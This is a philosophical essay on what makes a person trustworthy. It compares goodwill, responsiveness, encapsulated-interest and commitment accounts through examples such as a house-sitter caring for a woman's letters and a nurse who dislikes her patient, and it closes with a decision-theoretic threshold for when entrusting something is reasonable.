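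The claim about luck is the weakest part of the argument. Most people who keep old letters do so for sentimental reasons, so Sam could guess that Ruth does too, with better odds than a coin toss. If he were a paper conservator, he would know how to treat wet paper whoever had written on it. He could also ring Ruth's sister, who knows all about the letters, and if he saved them by following her advice, his success would not be luck. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that being told something gives us at best knowledge, not understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on what reliable people tell us.

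Hills could answer that Sam is only borrowing his sister's judgement. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", as opposed to someone who merely has access to one. Hills is making a point about character, but Ruth's interest is more practical. The sister may not answer the phone, and if she does, she can only advise on what Sam thinks to ask about. He won't ask about the shopping list if it looks to him like rubbish.

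So a trustee can succeed by more than luck without understanding the truster's reasons. But she is less reliable, and she will fail mostly where those reasons are unusual and there is nobody to ask. Ruth's promise to her friend is such a case, because the obvious guess about old letters leads Sam to do the wrong thing. The argument therefore supports a more limited condition, that trustees need to understand why a thing matters to the extent that they will have to make choices, without help, that depend on the truster's reasons.

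### The vault keeper

A bank's vault keeper looks after hundreds of locked boxes. He does not know what is in them or why the customers want it kept, and he is no worse at his job for that. If Ruth had left her letters at the bank, he would not have needed to know her reasons. It seems that someone can be trustworthy with a valuable thing without understanding why it matters.

If the keeper opened the boxes at night and read the letters, the customers would say that he had betrayed them. Nobody says that about a lock, which suggests that the customers do more than rely on him as they rely on the lock. He also has some discretion, since he has to decide what to do when smoke comes under the door, or when a man in tears arrives with his late mother's key and no papers.

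A better reply is that Ruth would not have left the vault keeper what she left Sam. In Baier's schema, C would be the safe and private storage of a closed box, and the keeper does need to understand why people want that. If he thought vaults existed only to stop burglars, he might see no harm in opening a box to check that the contents were dry, or in telling the man in tears whether his mother had left a will. A keeper who understands that customers also want privacy will do neither. The reasons he needs to understand are the same for every customer, and the bank could probably teach them to him in an afternoon.

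This reply could make the condition trivial, since one can always describe C narrowly enough for the trustee to understand it. To prevent that, the description has to match the choices that the truster leaves open. Ruth left Sam to decide what to do about wet envelopes, so he needed to understand the reasons relevant to that decision. The bank forbids the keeper to open a box whatever happens, so if the vault flooded he ought to contact Ruth and leave her letters alone. A neighbour who agrees to switch on a lamp at the times on a list does not need to understand any reasons. The neighbour has hardly any discretion either, so this is not a counterexample to the limited condition, but it refutes the claim that everyone we depend on must understand what we value.

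Trusters sometimes have good reason to prefer a trustee who, like a vault, protects something without knowing why it matters. Explaining why something matters to you can show another person how to hurt you. If Ruth's letters came from a secret lover, she might well choose a sitter who knew nothing about them, and accept that he would be less likely to save them in a flood.

### The swindler

Suppose instead that Sam is a swindler who has spent a year getting to know Ruth and understands exactly why the letters matter. He dries every sheet and rescues the shopping list, then sends her a note demanding five thousand pounds for their return. Baier remarks that criminals, rather than moral philosophers, have been the experts at telling different forms of trust apart. Sam understands Ruth so well that he can exploit her in a way an ordinary burglar couldn't. Understanding why a thing matters is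 therefore not enough to make someone trustworthy.

One could try to deny that the swindler understands. Dishaw discusses a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and then raise the price. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine, but he doesn't see why that should stop him. Dishaw thinks the manager has bad motives but also lacks a kind of understanding, because he fails to grasp that the wrongness of an action counts against doing it. A swindler who sees nothing in Ruth's distress that counts against the ransom note has the same defect.

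Sam can correctly explain why Ruth treasures the letters even if he does not see that other people ought to be careful with them. Someone could claim that you cannot understand why a thing matters to a person unless you see that this gives you a reason to be careful with it. Dishaw rejects a similar claim about wrongness, using an everyday comparison. Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the work pays well and helps people. Alice can understand why even if she does not know that ophthalmologists are doctors, since being a doctor was no part of Zoe's reason. Likewise, Ruth's reasons for treasuring the letters do not include the fact that other people ought to be careful with them.

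Dishaw's diagnosis fits a swindler who is indifferent to the wrong he does, but not one who is ashamed of it. In Dishaw's variation on his own case, the hedge fund manager concludes that he should not raise the price but cannot resist the profit, and Dishaw says that this failing is purely motivational. Sam might be deep in debt, hate what he is doing and know that Ruth's grief is a decisive reason against sending the note, yet send it anyway. He would then have every sort of understanding that Hills or Dishaw describes, and Ruth still could not trust him with the box.

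### Whose view of the good should guide the trustee

Now suppose Sam is an honest archivist. When he opens the envelopes, he finds that Ruth's husband knew a famous poet and wrote about him at length. In Sam's professional opinion, the letters have historical value that Ruth, who keeps them in a cardboard box, has never appreciated. He dries them well and sends copies to a university library. He thinks he understands better than she does why the letters matter, and he may be right about their historical value. But he has still wronged her, because she left the letters with him to keep for her, not for literary history.

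Baier imagines an old-fashioned father who leaves the care of his young children to their mother. Even if they disagree about how best to look after the children, he should defer to her, as Baier does to her plumber, provided he has reason to think she is using her discretion to care for the goods he wants cared for. But he would be foolish to go on trusting her if she had a "radically different version" of what the children's healthy development consisted in. On this view, experts have authority over the means, so Sam may ignore Ruth if she believes that a hairdryer is the best thing for wet paper. But his training gives him no authority over what she is keeping the letters for.

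With health, it is harder to separate the means from the end. A patient asks a surgeon to make her better, and the surgeon has to choose between an operation that would probably lengthen her life and a treatment that would leave her in less pain. Choosing partly means deciding what counts as better. The surgeon may also know things that bear on the patient's own view, such as how other patients felt about the operation five years later. She can tell the patient this, and if the patient changes her mind, the surgeon can act on the new reasons because they are now the patient's own. Sam cannot reach Ruth, so he has to act on the reasons she has, not those he hopes to persuade her of. He can still dry the letters, keep them private and make the case for the library when she gets back.

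This gives the truster the final say about the entrusted good, which seems right when the good is hers but more doubtful when the trustee is looking after a person. In Baier's example, a father may suspect that the mother is raising their daughters to be "patriarch-toppling Amazons", and Baier says that he will then sensibly withdraw his trust. But the daughters have an interest in how they grow up, and their mother may serve it better by disappointing him. If she understands his reasons, she knows what he would count as keeping his trust, but she still has to decide whether to follow his reasons or her daughters'.

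Legal trustees face this problem regularly. FFI Practitioner notes that the person who sets up a trust often changes his mind later, so the trustee has to balance his new wishes, the wishes written into the trust, and the beneficiaries' needs and interests. A trustee could understand all of these perfectly and still not know which should prevail. Something similar could happen in Ruth's study. Some of the letters on the floor might be ones her husband's daughter wrote to him as a child, and the daughter, who has been helping with the mopping, might ask to take them home. Sam can see why both she and Ruth want them. But Ruth left him the box, so he should probably dry the daughter's letters with the rest and not give any away until Ruth comes back.

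## What must move a trustworthy person

The swindler who dried Ruth's letters and then demanded money for them was competent and understood why they mattered to her, but his motive was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what motive a trustworthy person in his place would have had, and some think the motive doesn't matter as long as Ruth gets her letters back.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta took roughly this last view, a risk-assessment view. He held that a person is trustworthy when she is likely enough to help you, or at least not to harm you, for you to consider cooperating with her. Her motive doesn't matter, so a swindler who returned the letters because he was terrified of prison would count as trustworthy.

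Karen Jones objects to such views in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012. If fear, habit, vanity and kindness can all make people trustworthy, she argues, then trustworthy people have nothing in common except a tendency to do what they are trusted to do, and nobody could work out how to encourage trustworthiness in general. A bank may find it useful to know which borrowers tend to repay, whatever their reasons, but the word "reliable" already describes those borrowers.

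Philosophers mostly presented the rival accounts as accounts of trust, but Jones argues that each naturally pairs with an account of trustworthiness. Trust is a fitting response to trustworthiness, just as fear is a fitting response to danger. So if trusting Sam means relying on his goodwill, Sam needs goodwill to be trustworthy.

Suppose a nurse, Nora, is looking after Mr Hale, a patient she dislikes who has insulted her every night this week. She still gives him his painkillers on time, changes his dressing properly and moves his water within reach. He goes home on Friday, and neither wants to see the other again. Nora might be doing all this because he depends on her, because she is afraid of losing her job, or because she agreed to do it.

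### Goodwill

For Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will towards you, rather than on their habits or fear. You can depend on someone in both ways at once. Customers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard his shelves against poisoners because he cares about his profits, and also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't reduce his profits.

The goodwill in this example is slight. A loving parent has much more, and Baier uses the case of parent and child to explain when confidence is best founded. She writes that the best reason to expect someone to take good care of what you value is that it is a common good, so harming it would harm them too. The best reason to think your own good is a common good is that the other person loves you. A loving parent and a child may disagree about what the child's health requires, but the child has no reason to suspect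 ill will.

A child who feels less loved than her siblings can still have reason for confidence in her parents. They may care about her health and success out of pride, or because they want to carry on the family name. These motives probably cover fewer of the things she values than love would. A father who wants a successful heir will look after his daughter's schooling, but she might be unwise to trust him with her plan to give up law for pottery.

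The goodwill account explains why people feel betrayed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baier holds that feeling betrayed is the right response when you relied on someone to act out of goodwill and they did not. The account also explains why it is safe to leave a trustee some discretion. Someone who wishes you well has no motive to abuse it when you aren't looking, but someone who behaves well only out of fear may.

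Richard Holton objected that one can rely on goodwill without trusting. Suppose a confidence trickster tells a kind woman that his car has broken down and he needs money for a train. He relies on her goodwill for the lie to work, but he does not trust her. Zac Cogley replied that to trust someone is to believe that she *owes* you goodwill, which the trickster does not believe about his victim.

Holton's example is effective against a definition of trust as reliance on goodwill, but it shows less about trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the victim is not trustworthy for the trickster, because he does not trust her. This is hard to accept, since her character does not depend on who asks for help, and she would have given the same help to a driver whose car really had broken down.

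Jones raised a different difficulty in 1996, when she still held a version of the goodwill view. People sometimes find another person's trust unwelcome, for instance when an acquaintance starts treating them as a close friend. They object to the acquaintance counting on them, since they can hardly object to being thought to have goodwill. Jones therefore held that trust involves not only confidence in the trustee's goodwill but also the expectation that the thought of someone counting on her will move the trustee favourably.

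The harder question is whether a trustee needs goodwill at all. Suppose two bitterly divorced parents still trust each other with their daughter, though each would enjoy hearing of the other's misfortunes. Baier's idea of a common good offers a reply, because both parents care about their daughter's welfare even if neither cares about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the goodwill view as allowing goodwill towards the truster, whatever the trustee is looking after, or both.

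That reply explains why the mother can be confident that the father will feed their daughter and take her to the doctor. But suppose he decides that the girl is happier with him and refuses to send her back on Sunday evening. He may be acting out of love, and may even be right about where she is happier, but he has still overreached, and the mother would have good reason not to trust him again. She needs him to respect the terms on which she left their daughter with him, which is not quite the same as loving the child or being friendly towards the mother.

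It is also unclear what counts as goodwill. If it means friendly feeling, Jones argues, it excludes too many trustworthy people. If it includes honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes a "catch all" for any positive motive, even one that has nothing to do with the truster. Requiring only an absence of ill will does not obviously help. Jones describes a bad morning when she snarls at the whole world but still comes through for some of the people counting on her.

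Baier could answer that a bad mood is not ill will. This seems right, and it would let Nora dislike Mr Hale without becoming untrustworthy. But Baier called the terms vague and hoped to explain them by looking at people's various reasons for confidence. Those reasons include a promise from someone who, in words she adapts from Hume, "bears me no real kindness". She treats trust in contracts as a limiting case, but still as trust. If so, goodwill seems to be the most important ground for trust, but not a condition every trustee has to meet.

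### Responding to someone who counts on you

By 2012 Jones had dropped goodwill from her account and kept the part about being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you. The definition in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* has two conditions:

*B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain if B is competent in that domain and would, if A counted on her in it, take that fact as a compelling reason to act.*

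Counting on someone means planning around an expectation that will leave you worse off if it proves false. A compelling reason is hard, but not impossible, for other reasons to outweigh. For example, Nora may leave Mr Hale's dressing half finished if the patient in the next bed stops breathing, but not because Mr Hale called her an idiot.

Jones reaches this definition by asking why we need a concept of trustworthiness as well as one of reliability. People can protect themselves against a river by building embankments, but the river can't take their plans into account. A dog can anticipate what another dog will do. Human beings can also recognise that someone else's plans depend on their doing something, and treat this as a reason to do it. Since people can achieve much more together than alone, a word for this response is useful, partly so that adults can teach it to children by pointing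 out who is counting on them.

Different people can respond to the same reason because of different facts about themselves. Jones borrows an example from Michael Bratman: the members of a college admissions committee all count family ties in an applicant's favour, but one does so because it helps fundraising, and another because she thinks it honours an implicit promise to former students. Similarly, a friend may respond to your counting on her out of affection, and a doctor out of conscientiousness. If Nora is conscientious, she will see Mr Hale's thirst as a reason to move the glass, however little she likes him.

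Fear does not make a person trustworthy, and neither does hatred or indifference. Suppose Nora looks after Mr Hale only because his brother runs the hospital and would punish her for neglect. She must keep careful track of what Mr Hale wants, so she may look very attentive. But if one night she knew that the brother could never find out, she would have no reason left to move the glass. Jones uses this kind of test to show that a frightened person responds to the threat and not to the other person's dependence.

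She can also explain why goodwill seemed necessary. Being moved by someone's dependence on you already shows them some goodwill, and in her view the mistake is to look for further goodwill behind it. On her account, strangers in a large city can trust one another without long acquaintance or shared values. She thinks most people are "almost trustworthy" in many matters, because they recognise other people's dependence as a reason but give it too little weight. A hospital could therefore make its nurses more trustworthy by reducing conflicts between what patients need and what nurses have to do to keep their jobs.

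#### Showing that others can count on you

A person can meet Jones's definition without anyone knowing it, and then nobody benefits. So Jones distinguishes basic trustworthiness, which the definition describes, from *rich trustworthiness*, which also requires being willing and able to signal reliably what others can count on you for. Other people need to see you do things that show your competence and your concern for what they will need, not just hear you say "trust me."

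This is harder than it sounds, because people send signals whether or not they mean to. Mr Hale infers from Nora's uniform that she can work the pump beside his bed. If the pump is a new model that she hasn't learned to use, she has to recognize this and correct his impression. She also has to understand what he will take as a sign of competence, which may differ from what another nurse would. According to Jones, friends help people see their own strengths and limits accurately, and certifying bodies do something similar for professionals.

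Sometimes the signal fails because of the person receiving it. If Mr Hale refuses treatment from Nora because of her race, he fails to recognise her trustworthiness, which Jones regards as a form of disrespect. Untrustworthy people also signal well. The swindler presumably gave Ruth every sign that her letters were safe with him. Trusters therefore need a signal that is hard to fake, and Jones says less about how they could recognise one.

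#### Trust that prompts trustworthiness

Like Jones, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit emphasize responsiveness, but they give trust a more active part in producing it. On their account, when you trust someone, you show her that you are relying on her and expect her to take that into account when she chooses. Your trust can give her a reason she did not have before. Parents hope for this effect when they show therapeutic trust by lending a careless teenager the car.

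Pettit had earlier suggested that this works because people want others to think well of them. Jones groups him with theorists who think a less admirable motive can serve a useful purpose by a kind of "cunning". A desire for esteem seems to face the same difficulty as fear, since a teenager who cares only about his parents' good opinion has no reason to drive carefully if they will never hear about it. Pettit could answer that the desire for esteem only starts the process, and that a boy who begins by wanting praise may come to care about the people who rely on him. That is a plausible account of growing up, but it treats wanting esteem as a way to become trustworthy rather than as trustworthiness itself.

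The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of this type incomplete, because people often trust others who don't know they are being trusted. The strangers in Baier's library, for example, can't respond to trust they haven't noticed. This objection applies more strongly to McGeer and Pettit than to Jones, because they require the truster to make her reliance clear. Jones's definition concerns what the stranger *would* do if he realised that someone was counting on him, so he can be trustworthy without ever having a chance to show it.

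Some philosophers want a more moral motive than responsiveness. Carolyn McLeod identifies the motive as moral integrity, at least in typical cases, while Nancy Nyquist Potter treats trustworthiness in its fullest sense as a virtue. Jones disagrees, citing a spy inside the army of a genocidal regime. The regime and its opponents count on him for contradictory things, and he ought to let the regime down. She thinks it makes sense to say that being trustworthy to one side requires him to be untrustworthy to the other, whereas honesty could never require a lie. Potter can reply that a virtuous person responds to trust appropriately, which doesn't always mean fulfilling it, so the spy can let the regime down without any defect of character. This seems to describe the spy better as a person, but it doesn't make the regime any wiser to trust him, and Jones's definition concerns the relation between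 a particular truster and trustee.

### Self-interest

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, argued that a trustworthy person has a self-interested reason to look after your interests, usually because she wants her relationship with you to continue. She therefore counts your interests among her own, or "encapsulates" them. For example, a trader who hopes to keep selling to you for years has a good reason not to cheat you now.

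This *encapsulated-interest* account is attractive because it requires trusters to know so little. You may not know whether the trader is kind, but you can often tell whether she wants your business. The account also seems to separate trust from mere reliance, since Kant did not take his walks out of any interest in his neighbours' clocks. Shemmer lists as an open dispute whether a trustee's concern for the truster may be indirect in this way.

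Hardin discusses a case from *The Brothers Karamazov*, which Jones uses against him. An army officer and a merchant named Trifonov arrange to use army funds for private profit. The arrangement works well until the officer's posting ends. Trifonov then keeps the money he has borrowed and denies they ever had an arrangement.

Hardin could say that his theory predicts this. Trifonov was trustworthy while he had a reason to preserve the relationship, and the officer should have noticed that the reason was about to disappear. For Jones, the ending shows that even in the earlier years Trifonov was never responding to the officer's dependence on him. The officer's expectations mattered to him only as a guide to his own profit. Jones's reading fits ordinary speech better. On discovering the theft, the officer would be more likely to say that he had been wrong about Trifonov than that Trifonov had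 been trustworthy until then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case in which the relationship does not end. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants them to stay so he can daydream about having sex with them. He encapsulates enough of their interests to keep them from leaving, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

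A defender of Hardin might answer that the women trusted the employer only with their pay and conditions, which he did look after. Jones grants Hardin something similar when she says that a trustee need only encapsulate the interests that the truster is counting on her to advance. But the women presumably also count on the employer not to treat them as objects of fantasy, even if they have never thought about it. His interest in keeping them gives him no reason to respect that expectation, because they can't see what he is thinking. Much of what people entrust to others could be abused without their ever finding out, and self-interest protects them least in those cases.

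Hardin can make the account less harsh by allowing the trustee's interest in the relationship to come from love or friendship. A loving parent would then encapsulate her child's interests as fully as possible. But her love would explain why she is trustworthy, and the account would be much closer to Baier's common goods.

### Commitment

Katherine Hawley thought that other philosophers had focused on the wrong thing. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her 2014 paper, you always bring too much lunch to work because you misjudge quantities, and a colleague gets into the habit of eating what you leave. If you bring less one day, she goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint against you. Now suppose the two of you enjoy eating together, you tell her what you plan to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If you then bring nothing,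 she can reasonably expect an apology.

For Hawley, the difference is that you have now made a *commitment*. You may like your colleague equally in both cases. To trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it, while distrust is having that belief without relying on her. This explains why leaving a busy colleague alone is not distrust, since she never committed to helping you.

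The lunch example is also a problem for Jones. Suppose you notice that your colleague has stopped bringing her own food and is counting on your leftovers. If you don't take this as a compelling reason to pack extra food, Jones's definition makes you untrustworthy with respect to her lunch, which sounds unfair. Jones would reply that you can decline trust you never asked for without being at fault, provided you make it clear that she should withdraw it. So you ought to tell her to bring a sandwich. This is sensible advice, but it suggests that we ought to meet some kinds of reliance and not others, and Hawley offers a way to tell which.

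In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley described trustworthiness as avoiding commitments that one will not meet. In a review of the book, also titled *How To Be Trustworthy*, Lewendon-Evans notes that Hawley uses commitment to explain betrayal, distrust and non-reliance as well as trust. On Hawley's account, people can go wrong by breaking a commitment they could have kept or by taking on too many. Someone who generously agrees to help with every house move and school fair, but turns up to only half of them, is not trustworthy, even though he has plenty of goodwill and may be moved by the fact that others are counting on him. He would become more trustworthy if he learned to say no.

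According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawley holds that to be trustworthy it is enough to act in accordance with one's commitment "regardless of motive". The commitment does not have to be to the person doing the trusting. If your daughter's friend promises to drive her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do so, even though the friend promised you nothing. Mr Hale can likewise trust Nora because of what she agreed to do for the hospital.

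Margaret Urban Walker also accepts various motives. She thinks trusting people means holding them responsible for acting as they should, and she allows that a trustworthy person may act from pride in her role, or even from fear of penalties. Hawley objected that accounts of this kind do not say when such expectations are appropriate. She held that they are appropriate when the person trusted has the relevant commitment.

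That answer is only as clear as the idea of commitment, which Hawley used broadly to include commitments that are implicit, unwelcome, or attached to a role. She needed this breadth to explain cases like Baier's plumber. If he used explosives to settle a private grudge, Baier would not describe the wrong as breach of contract, but Hawley can say that a plumber's role carries an implicit commitment not to attack his customers. For the strangers in the library, she would have to say that everybody has a standing commitment not to attack other readers, and then "commitment" begins to mean little more than "obligation". Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp later based their account directly on obligations.

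Andrew Kirton also pressed the objection, with a case in which trust and commitment seem to conflict. A navy ship has sunk. The officers are fairly safe in lifeboats, while the enlisted men are struggling in the water. The rescuers have a duty to pick up officers first, but one of the enlisted men trusts them to ignore it. They pick up the officers first, and he nearly drowns and feels betrayed.

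Hawley could answer that the rescuers had another commitment, which any sailor would recognise, to save those in the greatest danger. Or she could say that their duty to the officers had an unwritten exception for such cases. Both replies are reasonable, but it would be hard to identify either the commitment or the exception without first judging what the rescuers ought to have done, and Hawley had hoped that commitments would explain such judgements.

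Critics have also attacked Hawley's account of distrust. Jason D'Cruz describes a financier who buys insurance that will pay out if borrowers default on their loans. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and doesn't rely on them to do it, yet he seems to be placing a bet rather than distrusting them. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* argues against Hawley's accounts of both trust and distrust but proposes amending them instead of abandoning them. The theory may need only a small change to handle the financier's case. It could require that a distrustful person be *unwilling* to rely on somebody, whereas the financier merely has no occasion to.

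### The nurse who dislikes her patient

The accounts give different verdicts on Nora, depending on why she looks after Mr Hale. In every case her work is equally good.

| Account | She acts because he depends on her | She acts only from fear for her job | She acts only because she agreed to | What the account requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill, understood as liking | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Not trustworthy | A friendly feeling |
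| Goodwill, understood as some concern for his welfare | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Doubtful | Concern, which need not be warm |
| Responsiveness | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy | Trustworthy only if his dependence counts with her as a reason | A reason, but no particular feeling |
| Encapsulated interest | Trustworthy only if caring for him also serves her interests | Trustworthy while her job depends on it | Trustworthy only if keeping her word serves her interests | An interest of her own |
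| Commitment | Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Trustworthy | Neither a feeling nor a particular reason |

The verdict on Nora's fear for her job stretches Hardin's account slightly. He usually has in mind someone who wants to continue the relationship with the truster, but Nora can't wait for Mr Hale to leave. Her interest is in staying on good terms with the hospital, which has an interest in how she treats him.

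Many patients depend on nurses who find them tiresome, and it would be absurd to call all of those nurses untrustworthy. Baier's account avoids this if goodwill means concern rather than liking, because a nurse can dislike a man and still be concerned that he is in pain. On this reading, Baier's verdicts differ from Jones's mainly when a nurse acts purely on principle.

The disagreement about fear is deeper, because Hawley accepts a nurse whom Jones and Baier reject. In the early hours, when the ward manager has gone home and Mr Hale is too drowsy to remember, the frightened Nora has no motive to bother with his water. Hawley can say that she will break her commitment on such a night and so is not trustworthy. But we can predict this only if we know what moves her. Even if trustworthiness consists only in keeping commitments, people who can't always watch those they trust have good reason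 to care about their motives.

### Keeping commitments coldly

Suppose Nora keeps all her commitments but feels nothing for her patients. One might say she is only dependable, like a standing order that sends the same flowers every birthday.

The comparison is unfair if she really does keep every commitment, because the flowers arrive without anyone paying attention to the person who receives them. A nurse undertakes to look after people, with some discretion about how, rather than to perform a list of tasks. That requires her to notice whether Mr Hale has gone quiet because he is frightened or because he is bleeding. If she paid no attention to him, she would sooner or later break her commitment, even if she carried out each written instruction. So a nurse can be trustworthy while being cold, as long as she is attentive.

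Two cold nurses with the same perfect record can still differ. Mr Hale keeps a gold watch in his bedside drawer, and there is a camera above the bed. One nurse leaves the watch alone because it is his and he has left it in her care. The other would take it at once if the camera broke, but it never does. Both act in accordance with their commitment, so they seem equally trustworthy by Hawley's formula. If Mr Hale could read their minds, he would trust only the first. Trustworthiness is supposed to make trust well placed, so it has to include what a person would do when nobody is checking. It is therefore fair to call the second nurse "only dependable".

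The first nurse can pass this test without affection for her patients. A settled belief that it is wrong to break one's word would be enough, and it might last through a bad week better than fondness. Jones would want to know whether the nurse is moved by Mr Hale's dependence on her or only by a wish to keep her own record clean. Mr Hale could ignore this question for most purposes, because a nurse who cared about her record even when nobody could see it would still bring him his water.

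A trusted person's motive matters when she has been entrusted with something that only affection can look after. Suppose a wife learns that her husband stopped caring about her decades ago and has stayed, faithful and considerate, only because he said he would. He has kept any promise to stay and be faithful. If he also promised to love her, he could not keep that promise by trying. She was right to trust him with the house and the children, but she had also counted on him to be glad to come home.

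## When it is reasonable and decent to entrust

Before any pipe burst, Ruth had to decide whether to leave her letters with Sam. She had only a rough idea of how well he understood why she kept them, and she could not know what would motivate him in an emergency. Most people who trust someone are in a similar position. They have to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and sometimes also whether decent people would keep up such an arrangement.

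### A threshold for entrusting

The simplest approach treats entrusting as a bet. The sociologist James Coleman proposed such a model in 1990. According to *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, the decision to trust in his model depends on the gain and loss the truster expects.

Let *p* be the chance that the trustee will look after the thing well. If he does, the truster ends up better off by *G* than if she had not entrusted it to him. If he fails, she ends up worse off by *L*. On average, entrusting brings her *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is greater than zero when

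*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose that leaving the letters with Sam saves Ruth a trip to the bank and a fee, worth 20 to her altogether, while losing them would cost her 180. The threshold is then 180/200, or 0.9, so she should leave them with Sam only if his chance of success is better than nine in ten. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those that follow.)

Sam has looked after many houses, and his former clients recommend him warmly. Suppose he succeeds in 99% of stays when nothing unexpected happens, but in only 50% when something does. If 5% of stays bring a surprise, his overall chance of success is

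0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9655,

which is comfortably above the threshold. But now suppose Ruth goes away for the whole winter and leaves Sam to deal with the builders and her post as well. With this much more discretion, perhaps 30% of stays would bring something unforeseen, and his chance of success would be

0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.843.

That is below the threshold, even though Sam's ability and references have not changed. With these success rates, Ruth should stop entrusting the letters to him once surprises affect more than about 18% of stays.

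Sam's record doesn't show his weakness because ordinary stays rarely test it. In twenty stays he would face one surprise on average, and he has about an even chance of getting through all twenty without a failure. So Ruth would learn more by asking his clients what he did when something went wrong than by asking how many were satisfied.

It can still be reasonable for her to give him more discretion, because a sitter who can manage the builders is worth more to her than one who only waters the plants. If the wider job raised her gain from 20 to 34, a chance of 0.843 would be just enough.

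Like the risk-assessment views of trust, the model accounts for how likely the trustee is to succeed but not for his motive. It also includes only the truster's gains and losses, though a parent who chooses a babysitter is mostly taking risks with the child's safety.

Coleman's model also takes the truster's estimates as given. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing, in which members earn money by bringing in new members, tell stories that change what a recruit expects to gain and lose. For example, having to recruit friends and family looks like a drawback until the recruiter presents it as a benefit. Joining may then be rational given the recruit's estimates, even though those estimates came from the recruiter.

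### Whether trust should follow the evidence

The formula assumes that the truster first estimates *p* from the evidence and then decides. Some philosophers think trust may properly go beyond the evidence, but Thomas Simpson argues in *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023) that it normally should not.

Simpson thinks people use the word "trust" for several different attitudes, so he asks what makes trust valuable instead of trying to define it. Trust is valuable partly because people can do far more by depending on others than they could alone, but only if the others do what they are relied on to do. Trust also expresses respect. If you ask a passer-by the way to the station, thank her, and then ask the man standing next to her the same question, she will probably feel insulted, because you have in effect told her that she was lying or incompetent.

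These two kinds of value can conflict. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, plausible rumours spread that the young doctor Lydgate has taken a bribe. Two of Dorothea's friends want to wait for evidence that clears him, but she refuses to withhold judgement, because doubting him would repudiate her friendship with him. In Richard Holton's example, a shopkeeper puts a man convicted of petty theft in charge of the till. She has good reason to think he may steal, but if everyone acted on that reason, he could never return to ordinary life.

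Simpson argues that trust is "normally evidence-constrained", by which he means three things. First, the practices of trusting and distrusting serve to direct trust towards trustworthy people, partly by encouraging people to be trustworthy. Second, because these practices persist, it is rational to start by trusting someone who invites trust, unless there is a reason not to. Third, where people have thoroughly absorbed norms of trustworthiness, trusters will seldom need to revise that starting assumption. The main exception he allows is repairing trust after a betrayal.

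You can reasonably ask a stranger for directions without investigating her first, because most strangers give honest directions, and that is itself evidence. Trusters also don't always have to be able to state their evidence. A parent may judge a babysitter well from small signs in his manner that she couldn't list. Externalist philosophers think her trust is justified if the process behind it is reliable, whether or not she can describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, by common-sense standards, people taking a serious risk sometimes need more than this. It also notes that such impressions can come from prejudice, which is a good reason to examine them, especially when they lead to distrust.

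People who refuse to trust get little chance to correct themselves. If Sam loses the letters, Ruth will know she chose badly, but if she turns him away, she may never find out that he would have saved them. Simpson remarks that such lost opportunities are easier to overlook than betrayals but may matter as much in the long run.

Simpson also cites many surveys that asked people whether most others can be trusted. Those who say yes report better health on average and do better economically, although one study found that too much trust lowers income. These correlations don't show that a wary person would gain by trusting more. People who live among honest neighbours have better evidence for trusting them, and may be healthier and better off because of their neighbours' honesty.

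#### Optimism

When Jones still held a goodwill view, she described trust as a kind of optimism about the trustee, not a belief. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes her remark that this optimism "restricts the inferences we will make" about what the other person is likely to do. When a friend is late for dinner, someone who trusts her supposes the traffic is bad, while a suspicious person supposes she doesn't care.

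The trusting interpretation need not go beyond the evidence. If the friend has been considerate for twenty years, those years are evidence of why she is probably late. Dorothea's loyalty may be reasonable in the same way if she knows Lydgate's character better than the gossips do.

But optimism can also sustain itself. Jones describes "affective looping", in which an emotion directs people's attention towards whatever supports it, and what they then notice seems to justify the emotion. She thinks distrust works the same way. Affective looping explains why trust survives small disappointments, but it gives us little reason to think the trust is well placed, since a swindler's victim could be caught in the same loop.

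#### Trusting someone in order to make them trustworthy

Pamela Hieronymi accepts that parents' hope of making a careless teenager more responsible can be a good reason to lend him the car, but she doesn't think it is a reason to trust him fully. She holds that full trust involves believing someone is trustworthy, and the usefulness of a belief has no bearing on whether it is true. If his parents lent him the car in this hope, the boy could fairly complain that they don't really trust him.

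Victoria McGeer thinks such trust can be more substantial than trust that merely follows the evidence. The parents' hope shows the boy what he could become, which may prompt him to live up to it. If he is likely to respond this way, trusting him is rational even by the standard of truth.

The decision model helps separate two cases that can be confused in this dispute. Suppose the parents' threshold is 0.9, and the boy's past behaviour suggests a chance of only 0.8 that he will drive carefully. If knowing that they trust him would raise that chance to 0.92, they should use the higher figure, because it is the chance that he will drive carefully if they lend him the car. McGeer's argument fits this case, and Simpson need not object, since the parents are still following evidence about how the boy responds to trust.

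But suppose being trusted would raise his chance only to 0.85. The parents might still lend him the car, because a small improvement now could make him a better driver and a better son for years. If they counted those later benefits, their gain might rise from 20 to 32 or more, enough to make the loan worth the risk. They would still expect him to misuse the car about one time in seven. Hieronymi's description seems right here, because the parents have a good reason to act as though they trusted him fully, even though they don't. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold would say they *accept* that he will drive carefully, meaning they plan on that assumption without having to believe it.

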